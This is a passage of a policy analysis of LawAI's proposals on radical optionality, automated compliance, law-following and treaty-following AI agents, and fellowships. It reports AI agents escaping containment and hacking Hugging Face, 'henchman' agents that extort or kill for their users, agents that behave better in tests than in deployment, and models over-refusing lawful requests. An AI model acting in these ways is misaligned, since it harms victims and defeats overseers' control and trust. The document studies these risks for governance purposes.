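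Trahan now wants to go further than the FRONTIER Act's text. On 19 November she called for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If federal law required developers to report an incident within three days, for instance, a state could still demand a report within one. This would answer Carson's objection, but it would give Frazier and Thierer little of the uniformity they wanted, since companies would still have to check the law in every state. It may therefore be harder to win Republican votes, and the bill would probably still need some to overcome a Senate filibuster.

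## Keeping options open: radical optionality and automated compliance

In 1992 Congress tried to settle the law on home taping with the Audio Home Recording Act, but the spread of personal computers made most of the act obsolete almost at once. Governments can also act too late, often because they underestimate fast growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency forecast that the growth of solar power would level off, but the industry grew by about 25% a year, doubling roughly every three years.

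Winter and Bullock (2026) use both examples in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how to govern AI without knowing what it will be able to do. They think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well later. The idea was already at least a year old, since Harvard Law School's *Radical Optionality* (2025) advertises an April 2025 talk on it. LawAI then made it the theme of its work for 2026.

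### The case for preparing first

Winter and Bullock rest their argument on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody can say with any confidence what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
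4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

They do not defend the first assumption, which they leave to a large existing literature.

Winter and Bullock first respond to libertarians such as Adam Thierer, who would rely on existing laws and voluntary standards. They concede a good deal to this view. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing smoke from dirtier fuels. But hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. They argue that if AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear fission, governments will certainly regulate it, and an unprepared government will do it badly. This comparison supports controls on particular dangerous uses better than it supports oversight of every frontier model, because a general-purpose model resembles the whole nuclear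 industry more than it resembles a bomb.

Other people want strict rules now. Under the toughest version of the precautionary principle, nobody could develop an AI system without first proving it safe. Winter and Bullock object that this ignores the harm regulation can do. They also doubt the argument that even a small chance of extinction justifies a ban. AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, they say, and authoritarian states would continue the research. They criticize regulating in advance based on predicted dangers, because they say governments have a terrible record of prediction and find bad rules hard to remove.

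Their last argument is that a treaty against frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so its supporters should back preparation in the meantime. This is sound advice unless preparation replaces stronger measures, and legislators who have passed a transparency law may well feel that they have dealt with AI.

### What governments would do now

| Area | Recommendation | Main difficulty |
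|---|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | Companies publish their safety policies and send sensitive test results to a federal agency | Protecting trade secrets |
| Audits | Independent or government auditors check the policies and whether companies follow them | More work for companies than reporting |
| Whistleblowers | Congress protects employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law | Some frivolous lawsuits and leaks |
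| Information sharing | Developers can exchange safety information without antitrust risk; agencies share test results with each other and with allies | Secure channels must exist before an emergency |
| Flexible rules | An agency defines "frontier model" and updates the definition; some rules wait for a trigger | Agencies are less accountable to voters than legislatures |
| Testing | Congress gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body, a statutory basis, more money and a wider role | Bills for federal testing have had little chance of passing |
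| Security | The government writes voluntary standards for protecting model weights and makes them a condition of grants and contracts | Companies without federal money can ignore them |
| Hiring | Agencies pay more, hire faster and can call on a reserve of outside experts | AI companies pay far more |
| State laws | Congress overrides them narrowly, once it has decided on federal policy | Congress passes few laws |

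Winter and Bullock say these measures would put a negligible burden on companies. Their best example is the reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which they estimate would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Audits and outside tests could cost more, especially if a company had to wait for results while a competitor released its model.

The strategy is "radical" because it would have governments spend almost unlimited money and political capital on preparation. Its proponents write that even a 5% chance of helping would justify a measure's cost a thousand times over.

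### Weakening the assumptions

That claim requires a very large benefit. If a $1 billion programme has a 5% chance of success, success must be worth $20 billion for the programme to break even, and $20 trillion to justify the cost a thousand times over. At a 0.5% chance, the break-even benefit rises to $200 billion, which is still small next to the damage a serious catastrophe could do.

A modest programme therefore makes sense even to someone who thinks transformative AI is unlikely soon. LawAI puts CAISI's budget at roughly $10 million a year, so the government could multiply it by ten and still spend very little by federal standards. Almost unlimited spending is much harder to defend on that assumption. It would also compete with efforts to address other risks, such as pandemics, for money and for political capital, which is scarcer.

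Deep uncertainty is a reason to keep options open only if the government will learn something useful before it has to decide. If regulators already know that a danger is serious and what would reduce it, they have a reason to act now. The theft of model weights may be such a case. Winter and Bullock call it an important national security issue, yet they recommend voluntary standards.

Even if private bodies could do most of the oversight, governments would still need some capacity, though perhaps less. Winter and Bullock point out that the main proposals for private regulation require a competent government office to license the regulators.

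The conclusion depends most on how long preparation takes. If a government could build capacity in a few weeks, it could safely wait. If transformative AI is two years away and preparation takes five, a government that only prepares will be three years late, and a crude temporary rule might serve it better. The strategy works best between these extremes, when waiting is risky but there is still time to prepare.

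### Finding experts in an emergency

The recommendation on hiring draws on an earlier report, *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), about how the US government could bring in outside AI specialists within days or weeks of a crisis. Joe O'Brien, Zoe Williams and colleagues wrote it for LawAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Cambridge ERA. It describes seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years. In one, an AI agent escapes its controls and spreads across networks. In another, a defence system misclassifies what it detects and sets off an accidental military escalation.

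Most people who could help work outside government. Suppose an agency wants to borrow a security researcher from an AI company. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies share a borrowed worker's salary with her employer, but it excludes for-profit companies. The agency could appoint her as an expert or consultant, but then she could not do work that its regular employees already do. An appointment under "Schedule A", a more flexible hiring power, would let her do more, but the agency could not share her salary with the company. Even these faster routes usually take three to six months. If she needs access to the most sensitive intelligence, she must be a US citizen, and her clearance will take at least six months and often a year or more. She may also own shares in her employer, and would be unlikely to sell them for a few weeks of public service.

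The report's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet members and give them clearances in advance, train them in joint exercises, and call them up for short periods. Their jobs would be protected much as military reservists' jobs are. The proposal fits radical optionality because taxpayers would pay for the corps and the same people could help in many kinds of emergency.

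However, many of the best candidates work for a few companies, which would need them most during the same emergency. If one company's model had caused the crisis, its competitors' employees might have to examine its secrets. O'Brien and colleagues recognise these problems and suggest barriers that keep some information from some experts. Such barriers would be awkward to maintain when the experts' job is to find out what went wrong.

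In June 2026 President Trump ordered something similar. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 120 days to "initiate efforts" towards a reserve of AI experts from outside government. They could meet the early October deadline without enrolling anyone. Few people dispute the shortage. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, complains in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* of slow hiring and of federal pay scales that stop at around $250,000. In *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Horizon announced a fellowship to move experts into federal offices quickly.

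### Rules that wait for a tool

Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, who generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, looked for a compromise on timing. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) starts from the cost of obeying rules. California estimated the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy act at about $55 billion. If AI systems can do much of the work of compliance, the same rules will become cheaper to follow. An AI system could test another model for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents and draft reports to regulators.

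Ohm (2025) had already argued in *Toward Compliance Zero* that automation would bring compliance costs close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain. Software cannot physically guard a data centre, and some safety tests need people. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights, better software will not shorten the wait. In an article for Lawfare, they add that companies also lose whatever else they could have done with the resources they use for compliance.

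A rule that takes effect today costs money before these savings arrive. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an "automatability trigger", under which the legislature passes a rule now but it takes effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply.

Their example is a law against exporting certain model weights without permission. It covers models that took more than $10 million of computing to train and that would make it much easier for someone without advanced biological training to engineer a pathogen. "Much easier" means a 50% higher chance of success, or half the cost, compared with having only the internet. Checking for this now takes human experts, whom a small company might struggle to afford. The law would therefore start one month after the secretary of commerce found that an automated tool met four conditions:

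- It can determine whether the law covers a given model.
- It wrongly flags at most 1% of the models that the law does not cover, and misses at most 1% of those it does.
- Every company subject to the law can use it on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model.
- It gives a clear summary that a person can review.

The numbers are placeholders for legislators to change. A $10,000 test would add only 0.1% to the cost of a model that took $10 million to train. But the test only determines whether the law applies. A company whose model is covered might then have to apply for permission or give up a foreign market, and the clause does not limit those costs.

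### What 1% errors would mean

How useful such a tool is depends on how many models are dangerous. The table shows the results for 1,000 models, assuming the tool makes errors at exactly the permitted rates and the errors are independent.

| Dangerous models among 1,000 | Expected number missed | Harmless models flagged | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Chance of missing at least one |
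|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | about 10 | 17% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.2 | about 10 | 67% | 18% |
| 100 | 1 | 9 | 92% | 63% |

If only two models are dangerous, about five in six warnings are false. Human experts would have to check each warning, which would bring back some of the cost the tool was meant to remove. If 100 are dangerous, most warnings are right, but the tool will probably miss at least one, which could be serious because nobody can recall weights that have spread abroad.

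A developer could alter a dangerous model slightly and test it again. If each version had an independent 1% chance of passing, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 versions passed, for $1 million in fees. In practice the errors would not be independent. Worse, as O'Keefe and Frazier mention, someone could use the tool's verdicts to train a model to be good at engineering pathogens.

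It would also be hard to show that a tool was accurate enough. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, testers would need to see it catch every one of about 299 models known to be dangerous, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. It would be bad for that many dangerous models to exist. Testers could use variations on a few models instead, but they would learn less about how the tool handles new designs. If the secretary insisted on strict proof, the law might never take effect.

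### An unwilling secretary

A simpler flaw in the sample clause is that nothing in it forces the secretary to make a finding. In LawAI's companion article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, O'Keefe and Frazier concede that a strongly deregulatory administration could therefore delay the law well beyond what legislators intended. They say better drafting could help but do not supply the text.

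Congress could require a decision every year and let outsiders sue if the secretary missed the deadline or ignored good evidence. It could also give the decision to an independent technical body. The surest remedy is a fixed date on which the law takes effect whatever the secretary does. Legislators would then have to guess at the timing, which the trigger was supposed to avoid, but they could choose a late date as a backstop. They would also have to guard against a secretary so eager to regulate that he or she approves a poor tool.

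AI developers also have a reason to delay, because they are among the best placed to build the tool, but building it would bring the law into force against them. O'Keefe and Frazier reply that passing such a law would signal a future market for compliance tools. But until a tool exists, no company has to comply, so none needs to buy one. The subsidies and advance purchase commitments they suggest would address this problem better than the signal alone.

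Finally, AI might become dangerous before it can automate compliance. In the companion article, O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably less dangerous, at least for risks that grow with general ability. Specialised models do not fit this pattern. For example, the drug-discovery program MegaSyn proposed toxic molecules but could not have filled in a compliance report.

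### Delay, overreach and the events of 2026

People who want stricter rules can fairly say that keeping options open may turn into doing nothing. Winter and Bullock would regulate once the need is clear, but they give no test for when that is. After Bullock (2026) restated the argument in a July newsletter, a reader replied on AI Frontiers that deciding when to use the option was the harder problem. The essay itself contains evidence for this objection, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If Congress starts writing a law when the danger is obvious, it may well finish too late. An automatability trigger with a fixed backstop would help, because Congress would have voted years earlier.

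Libertarians have the opposite fear, that an agency with new powers and staff will look for reasons to use them. Cheap compliance could add to the problem, since legislators would have one less reason to limit the number of rules. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their proposals only gather information or improve skills, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies. They left out wider emergency powers because a government could use them to punish its opponents.

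The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, issued less than two months after the essay's date, gives some support to both sides. Winter and Bullock had warned that an unprepared government might regulate clumsily and too harshly. The order fits that warning, since Commerce rushed it out without a published standard. But a lack of testing may not have been the main problem, because the government had reportedly tested Fable 5 before its release. Supervision by elected officials didn't prevent the order either, since it came from a member of the president's cabinet. A legal duty to publish standards and give reasons might have helped more than extra testers.

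The incidents that followed make a stronger case for preparation. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious containment failures at around the same time, according to LawAI. Only eight months earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had described an escaped agent as a plausible crisis. The public knew of these failures because the organisations chose to disclose them. A report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had warned that voluntary information-sharing would probably be insufficient as companies had more to lose from openness.

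The government has since built some of the capacity Winter and Bullock wanted, though with less openness. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". Later that month, the National Security Agency had a leading part in a new voluntary testing programme, but the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were involved (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

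Intelligence agencies have the security expertise that Winter and Bullock say AI companies lack, and can handle test results that would be dangerous to publish. But the essay also calls for close supervision by Congress and for public disclosure, so that independent researchers can check what companies say. Both are harder when the testing is secret and companies can decline to take part.

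## AI agents that are required to obey the law

LawAI's proposal for law-following AI would require AI agents to obey the law even when their users told them to break it. This is more ambitious than the automatability trigger, which would use AI to make laws cheaper for companies to obey. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Winter and Janna Tay, sets out the proposal. Ramakrishnan teaches at Yale Law School, and Tay is a research scholar at LawAI.

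### Loyal agents and illegal orders

An agent that can do an office worker's job can also commit fraud, extortion and money laundering, since people carry out these crimes largely on computers. In one of the article's scenarios, an agent finds a 16-year-old whose cryptocurrency holdings have just risen to $100,000. It makes fake pornography of him and threatens to send it to his family and classmates unless he hands over 90% of the money.

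The next premise is that a loyal agent will not necessarily be lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its user and the risk of getting caught is low enough. A henchman might still obey most laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. Prosecutors could not threaten it with prison or offer it a deal to testify against its boss, as they could with a human henchman. Some users would want an AI henchman, and a developer who wanted a lawful agent could also end up with a lawless one, because no training method reliably gives agents the goals their developers intend. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which would normally be a crime if a person did it.

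The danger is greatest in government. Courts can often make a private company pay for harm, but officials have various immunities, states usually pay damages on their employees' behalf, and a president can pardon federal crimes. One remaining safeguard is that subordinates may refuse orders. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though the extent of that right is unclear. A leader who wants to seize power needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. Replacing them with AI agents that always obeyed would remove this check.

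The article illustrates this with a president who is losing an election in 2032 and orders "Cyber SEAL Team Six", a group of military AI agents, to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. The scenario adapts a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, the 2024 case on presidential immunity. A human soldier given the same order would have a duty to disobey it.

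Even rare refusals to follow illegal orders can stop a plan that needs many people. O'Keefe and colleagues give no figures on how often subordinates refuse, and history has many examples of people who obeyed. But if 50 officials have to cooperate and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all 50 go along is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Real refusals are not independent, since people watch what their colleagues do, but 50 copies of one AI model are far more alike than 50 people and will probably all obey or all refuse. This strengthens the case for designing agents to refuse illegal orders. It also means that if the model misreads a law, every copy will make the same mistake. Governments could reduce that risk by using models from several developers.

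O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about agents that exercise government power and are unsure when private agents should have to meet the same requirement. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter version of the argument, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask governments to verify that agents will obey the law before giving them official power. O'Keefe and colleagues reject the simpler safeguard of keeping agents out of government because citizens would lose the benefits, officials may need trustworthy AI to supervise other AI, and foreign governments would use agents anyway. These are good reasons against a general ban, but they hardly apply to a job like running a prison, where slower work may be acceptable in exchange for the added safety.

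### Which laws, and how much doubt

Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to train agents to follow the law in general. They consider the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) much more important than minor rules such as jaywalking laws, but leave the exact list of laws open.

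If developers trained agents to follow moral values instead, a few companies would choose those values. Google had tried to make Gemini's pictures of people more varied, and in early 2024 Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. Critics blamed the company's politics. Laws, by contrast, come from elected legislatures, people mostly agree on where to find them, and courts settle disputes about what they mean.

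This reasoning works much better in a democracy than in a dictatorship, where it may be illegal to criticise the government. But democracies also pass unjust laws. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime to help people escape from slavery, and a law-following agent would have refused to book their passage north. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the law need not be an agent's only constraint and that agents could also reason morally. Moral reasoning would give an agent more grounds for refusing orders, but it would not let the agent break an unjust law unless its designers permitted some disobedience. O'Keefe and colleagues think legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, but they do not say how much they would allow an agent.

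Vague law is a more common problem. The article leaves open how much legal risk an agent may take, but the answer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose wrongly refusing a lawful order does harm *C*, wrongly carrying out an illegal one does harm *H*, and the agent puts the probability of illegality at *p*. Refusing does less expected harm when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). The agent should therefore refuse above 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and above 1% if wrongly obeying is 99 times worse. Somebody would have to set these values for each kind of work, and a developer, an agency and a legislature might choose very different ones.

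The agent also needs a way to estimate *p*. If it relied on its own reading of the law, it might act on eccentric conclusions. It could instead predict how a court would rule, considering only legitimate grounds for the ruling. The chance that the judge would take a bribe, or that the president would pardon everyone involved, has no bearing on whether an act is legal. Federal judges already work under a similar limit when they predict how a state's highest court would rule. A single judge's ruling could also change how every agent in the country behaves, so the article suggests that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such cases first.

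An agent can also be too strict. At a LawAI workshop in August 2025, critics compared law-following AI to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they support the law. One of their examples, reported in Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), is a speed camera that Zurich removed after it had issued millions in fines. Legislators often write rules that are broader than they expect to see enforced, so an agent that applied every rule to the letter would change their effect. An agent might also discriminate. If its model had learned from training data that men commit more violent crime, it might refuse a man's request and grant the same request from a woman. Limiting the duty to serious laws would reduce the problem of strictness, but discrimination could arise with those laws in particular.

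The article's scenarios involve only American law, but agents work across borders, and legal systems can conflict. An American court may order a company to produce emails that European privacy law forbids it to export, and an agent bound by both could not legally send the emails or withhold them. Human lawyers face the same conflict and usually negotiate or go back to the court, so the agent could pass such questions to them. For routine work, someone would have to tell the agent whose law comes first, which would give companies back some of the choice that the design is supposed to take away.

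### A warden's order

O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prisoner who has to take medicine every day for a month or suffer permanent damage to his eyesight. After he is disrespectful to a guard, the warden decides to make an example of him by stopping the medicine. Under *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), prison officials violate the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments, if they are deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages, which the state will probably pay.

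If an AI agent running a prison tricks the medical staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, the prisoner may recover nothing in court. The federal civil rights statute allows suits only against a "person", the staff did not act deliberately, and some states are almost completely immune from suits in their own courts.

Suppose the human warden is still in charge and an agent manages the pharmacy. The warden orders it to stop the doses and attaches a forged note from the prison doctor. A henchman would consider only whether anyone could trace the decision back to the warden. A law-following agent would first check whether it has to follow the Eighth Amendment, which any sensible list of laws for a prison would include. It would then predict how a court would view the order. The order is probably lawful if the note is genuine, because the doctor has then changed the treatment. But if the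 note is forged, the warden is interfering with prescribed treatment, which the Supreme Court condemned in *Estelle*.

Suppose the agent puts the chance of forgery at 60%, because the note came from the warden on the day he disciplined the prisoner. It should then refuse even if the two possible mistakes were equally bad, and going blind is much worse than taking a few unnecessary doses of most medicines. If going blind is 19 times worse, the agent should refuse whenever the chance of forgery is above 5%. The agent would keep dispensing the medicine and ask the doctor, who could settle the question with one message.

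The warden could still look for a human pharmacist willing to help him. He could also split the plan into orders that each look lawful, such as moving the stock to another prison and freezing new purchases, and give them to different agents. The agent would not have to report him, because a duty to refuse an order does not include a duty to tell anyone about it. Refusal would prevent the easiest version of this abuse, but other people would still have to watch for the rest.

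### The president's reading of the law

The case is harder if the prison is federal and the order comes with an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declaring it lawful. A president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and usually delegates this to that office. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require AI agents to refuse such an order without intruding on the president's authority, and they leave the answer to later research.

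This is probably the most serious gap in the proposal, because the most dangerous orders may well come with such an opinion. If agents have to accept it, they won't restrain a president whose lawyers are willing to approve those orders. If they can reject it, software trained by a company will overrule an elected president's interpretation of the law. Predicting how a court would rule often won't help, because many legal questions inside the executive branch never reach a court.

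*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture that LawAI republished, begins with *The Imperial Presidency*, Arthur Schlesinger's 1973 history of how presidents expanded their power to act alone. The lecture's title refers to the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. A president works through roughly two million civilian employees, who can delay, object or resign. AI agents that carried out every instruction would give the president control that has so far existed mainly in theory.

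Designing agents to follow the law would address only part of this worry. They would refuse illegal orders, but the president would still gain power because they would carry out lawful orders at once and without argument. Supporters of the theory would welcome that, since voters elect the president and not the civil service. Others value the delay that human officials can cause, because it gives Congress, the courts and the press time to react to a policy that is legal but unwise.

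### Duties without personhood

Modern law imposes duties on people, or on companies and states that act through people. O'Keefe and colleagues want it to impose duties on AI agents directly. They propose a category called the "legal actor" for anything that the law treats as capable of its own actions and places under duties, whether or not it has rights. They compare an AI agent to a knife that could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, and they argue that it would be reasonable to require such a knife to do so.

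The law already recognizes some rights without duties, such as protections for corpses and some rivers. Duties without rights are much rarer. The authors acknowledge that the troubling historical example is slavery and say that nobody should use it as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for better precedents in comparative law, including Spanish law, and identifies kinds of entity that have only very limited rights and duties.

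Many crimes also require a mental state, such as intent. A court could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, training or written reasoning, though that reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. Lawmakers could also write rules for agents that don't require a mental state. For example, a person commits deceptive business practice only if they know a statement is false or recklessly ignore the risk that it is. The rule for agents could forbid any false statement made to obtain someone's property. This seems the better approach for designing agents, because the victim loses the same amount whatever the agent intended.

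Legislators could achieve much of this by treating AI agents as if they had legal duties, without actually imposing any on them. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries if the model's conduct would have counted as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had an adult human done the same.

An actual duty would make the agent's own conduct unlawful. A court could then cancel a contract or an official decision even if no human had done anything wrong, and lawmakers could give agents duties that no human has. But an agent cannot pay damages or serve a sentence, so someone else has to bear the consequences either way. In the prison case, a duty on the AI warden would not by itself compensate the prisoner. Congress would have to let him sue the government, as O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest. It could use the fiction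 to do this, by allowing a suit whenever a human official would have been liable. The fiction therefore seems sufficient for compensation, and it avoids most of the argument about what an agent is.

Some participants at the workshop objected that the proposal for actual duties would distract attention from developers. According to the article, developers would have their own duty to build lawful agents, which is a convincing answer as long as legislators impose that duty too. Other participants said that an agent accused of breaking the law would need some rights, such as a lawyer and an appeal, for the decision to be fair. The organisers conceded in the Lawfare proceedings that this seems correct. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, would go further and give agents property rights, so that those with goals of their own would have a reason to trade with people instead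 of fighting them.

### Testing agents and enforcing the duty

Developers already try to make their models law-abiding. In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to comply with applicable laws, and Anthropic trained Claude to prefer the answers least related to illegal activity. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies developers should consider.

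A model has to understand the law to follow it, and models have improved quickly at that. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, although models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. GPT-5 later scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the benchmark. In law school exams, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. When judging negligence, models, like human jurors, give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more.

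Knowing the law is poor evidence of obeying it, since a lawyer can know the law and still break it. Refusal tests are better evidence. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4.5 refused between 85% and 99% of forbidden requests but complied with only 71% to 85% of permitted ones, so it wrongly refused at least 15% of permitted requests. An office could not work with an assistant that refused one lawful order in seven. An assistant would make fewer mistakes in ordinary office work than in tests built around sensitive requests. The tests also measured compliance with OpenAI's content rules, which differ from the law. In a 2024 study, Norman Mu and colleagues found that almost all the models they tested struggled to follow simple rules, even in straightforward cases.

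A more direct test would give an agent a task it could finish faster by breaking the law, and vary the apparent risk of detection. A henchman would break the law more often when detection seemed unlikely, while a law-following agent would behave the same throughout. The tester would have to make the situation convincing, because an agent that recognised the test might obey the law only until it ended.

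The article considers several ways to enforce the duty.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | An agent gets a government job only if it reaches a minimum score in tests of lawful behaviour | Agents may behave better in tests than at work |
| Liability | Victims sue the developer or user of a lawless agent | Immunities protect governments and their officials |
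| Cancelling results | Courts void contracts and official decisions that a lawless agent brought about | Comes too late for physical harm |
| Identification | Government agents deal only with agents that carry proof of lawful design | Depends on reliable certificates |
| Chip controls | Chips run only certified agents | Older chips would still run the others |

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer that AI agents be approved before they do sensitive government work. They are much less sure about requiring approval for private agents, since strict licensing could slow innovation and restrict personal liberty. The law could instead require developers to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably.

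Some workshop participants thought that liability could control private companies well enough. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota was more doubtful. Companies buy insurance, so liability makes them more careful only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help reduce it, and insurers do not seem to have achieved much in cybersecurity. Few participants disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human employees. The case for approval in advance is therefore stronger in government, although the approving agency would be part of the government that wants to use the agents. A president would find it harder to pressure an independent tester, or one that answers to Congress.

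### Treaties, weapons and chips

Governments hesitate to sign agreements on advanced AI partly because they may not accept the inspections needed to check that everyone complies. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) suggest that states use agents designed to follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. For example, two rival states could promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems, and each could deploy cyber agents that would refuse to take part in such an attack. Naming the treaty in advance also avoids much of the problem of choosing between legal systems.

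Each side would still need to know that the other's agents had this design, and that it was not keeping a second set without it in reserve. Inspectors might have to examine models and data centres, which governments guard closely, though that could be easier to accept than monitoring every military operation. Disputes over a treaty's meaning would also be harder to settle than disputes over domestic law, because many treaties give no court the power to decide them, which would leave an agent with no ruling to predict.

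The laws of war show how difficult the legal judgments can be. Before an attack, commanders have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and Germany has said that "no abstract calculations" of that advantage are possible. An autonomous weapon that judges wrongly can kill civilians, or endanger the soldiers who rely on it by refusing to fire on a lawful target. International law mostly regulates how states use weapons, though it also regulates some designs, such as poisoned weapons. A treaty-following requirement would regulate the agent's design, and the Lawfare proceedings suggest that it fits best where rules on use alone cannot ensure compliance.

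O'Keefe had taken a similar approach in Chips for Peace, his 2024 proposal for the United States and its allies to lead on safe and beneficial AI. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Chips for Peace relies on governments controlling computing hardware before any harm occurs, while the proposal for law-abiding agents relies on them controlling how agents are designed. The two proposals could be combined so that the most powerful chips ran only certified agents. Inspectors could then check a state's promise partly by counting its chips, although they would still have to find any it had hidden.

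## Fellowships, events and ties to law schools

LawAI relies on outside scholars to refine ideas such as law-following AI, and it has trained researchers through fellowships since 2020.

### The first fellowships and the Oxford institute

The Summer Research Fellowship gave law students, doctoral candidates and postdocs eight to ten weeks to research a topic under a more senior supervisor. The Legal Priorities Project chose six fellows from 72 applicants in 2020 and 15 from 148 in 2021. Most proposed their own topics, so the subjects varied widely. Marta Kartawik studied the economic regulation of AI, and José Villalobos examined whether lawsuits could reduce existential risk. Colin Bradley placed two fellowship papers, one of them about counting people for electoral districts, in the Yale Law Journal and the Stanford Law Review. The project later decided that fellows should choose from a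 list of topics, so that decision-makers would be more likely to use the research.

In 2022 the project tried a shorter and larger programme, the Legal Priorities Summer Institute. This was a one-week course in Oxford for law and policy students and people early in their careers. Participants heard talks on catastrophic climate change and on using litigation to limit biological risks, and discussed AI governance with researchers from Cambridge. They also planned their careers with an adviser from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement. The institute had 473 applicants for 35 places. Almost half of the applicants were undergraduates, and 94 came from Oxford.

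The Legal Priorities Project wanted the institute to reach people who were new to its ideas. Of the applicants, 402 (85%) had little or no previous exposure to longtermism, compared with 14 of the 35 participants (40%). The institute accepted 3.5% of these newcomers and 30% of the 71 other applicants. Applicants who already knew the subject may have written better applications. Even so, the institute brought in fewer new people than it could have, and those who already knew the ideas were probably more likely to work on them without attending.

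### Three tracks

LawAI runs a summer fellowship and added a winter one in early 2026. Each has three tracks. The table lists the current summer terms, as given in LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships*.

| Track | Who it takes | Where fellows work | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | People with legal training who know the US law relevant to AI | Washington, DC, preferably in person | $2,000 a week, plus $10,000 for those who move there |
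| EU Law | People with a background in law | Cambridge, England, preferably in person | £1,000 a week, plus £7,000 for those who move there |
| Legal Frontiers | Lawyers, but also economists, historians, computer scientists and others | Mostly remote | $1,800 a week in the US, £1,000 in the UK or EU |

The ten-week fellowship pays $30,000 to a US fellow who moves to Washington and £17,000 to an EU fellow who moves to Cambridge, so people who could not afford an unpaid internship can take part. On its general page, LawAI asks EU applicants to have studied or worked in EU law, but *Summer Research Fellowship (EU Law)*, its notice for 2027, lists such experience as desirable but not required.

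According to that notice, fellows agree on a project with a mentor. They may write a report or a law review article, or do research for LawAI's own projects. They attend team meetings, present their work and comment on other fellows' projects. Each summer the fellows spend a week together in Washington or Cambridge, where they question outside experts. In 2025 the speakers included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member.

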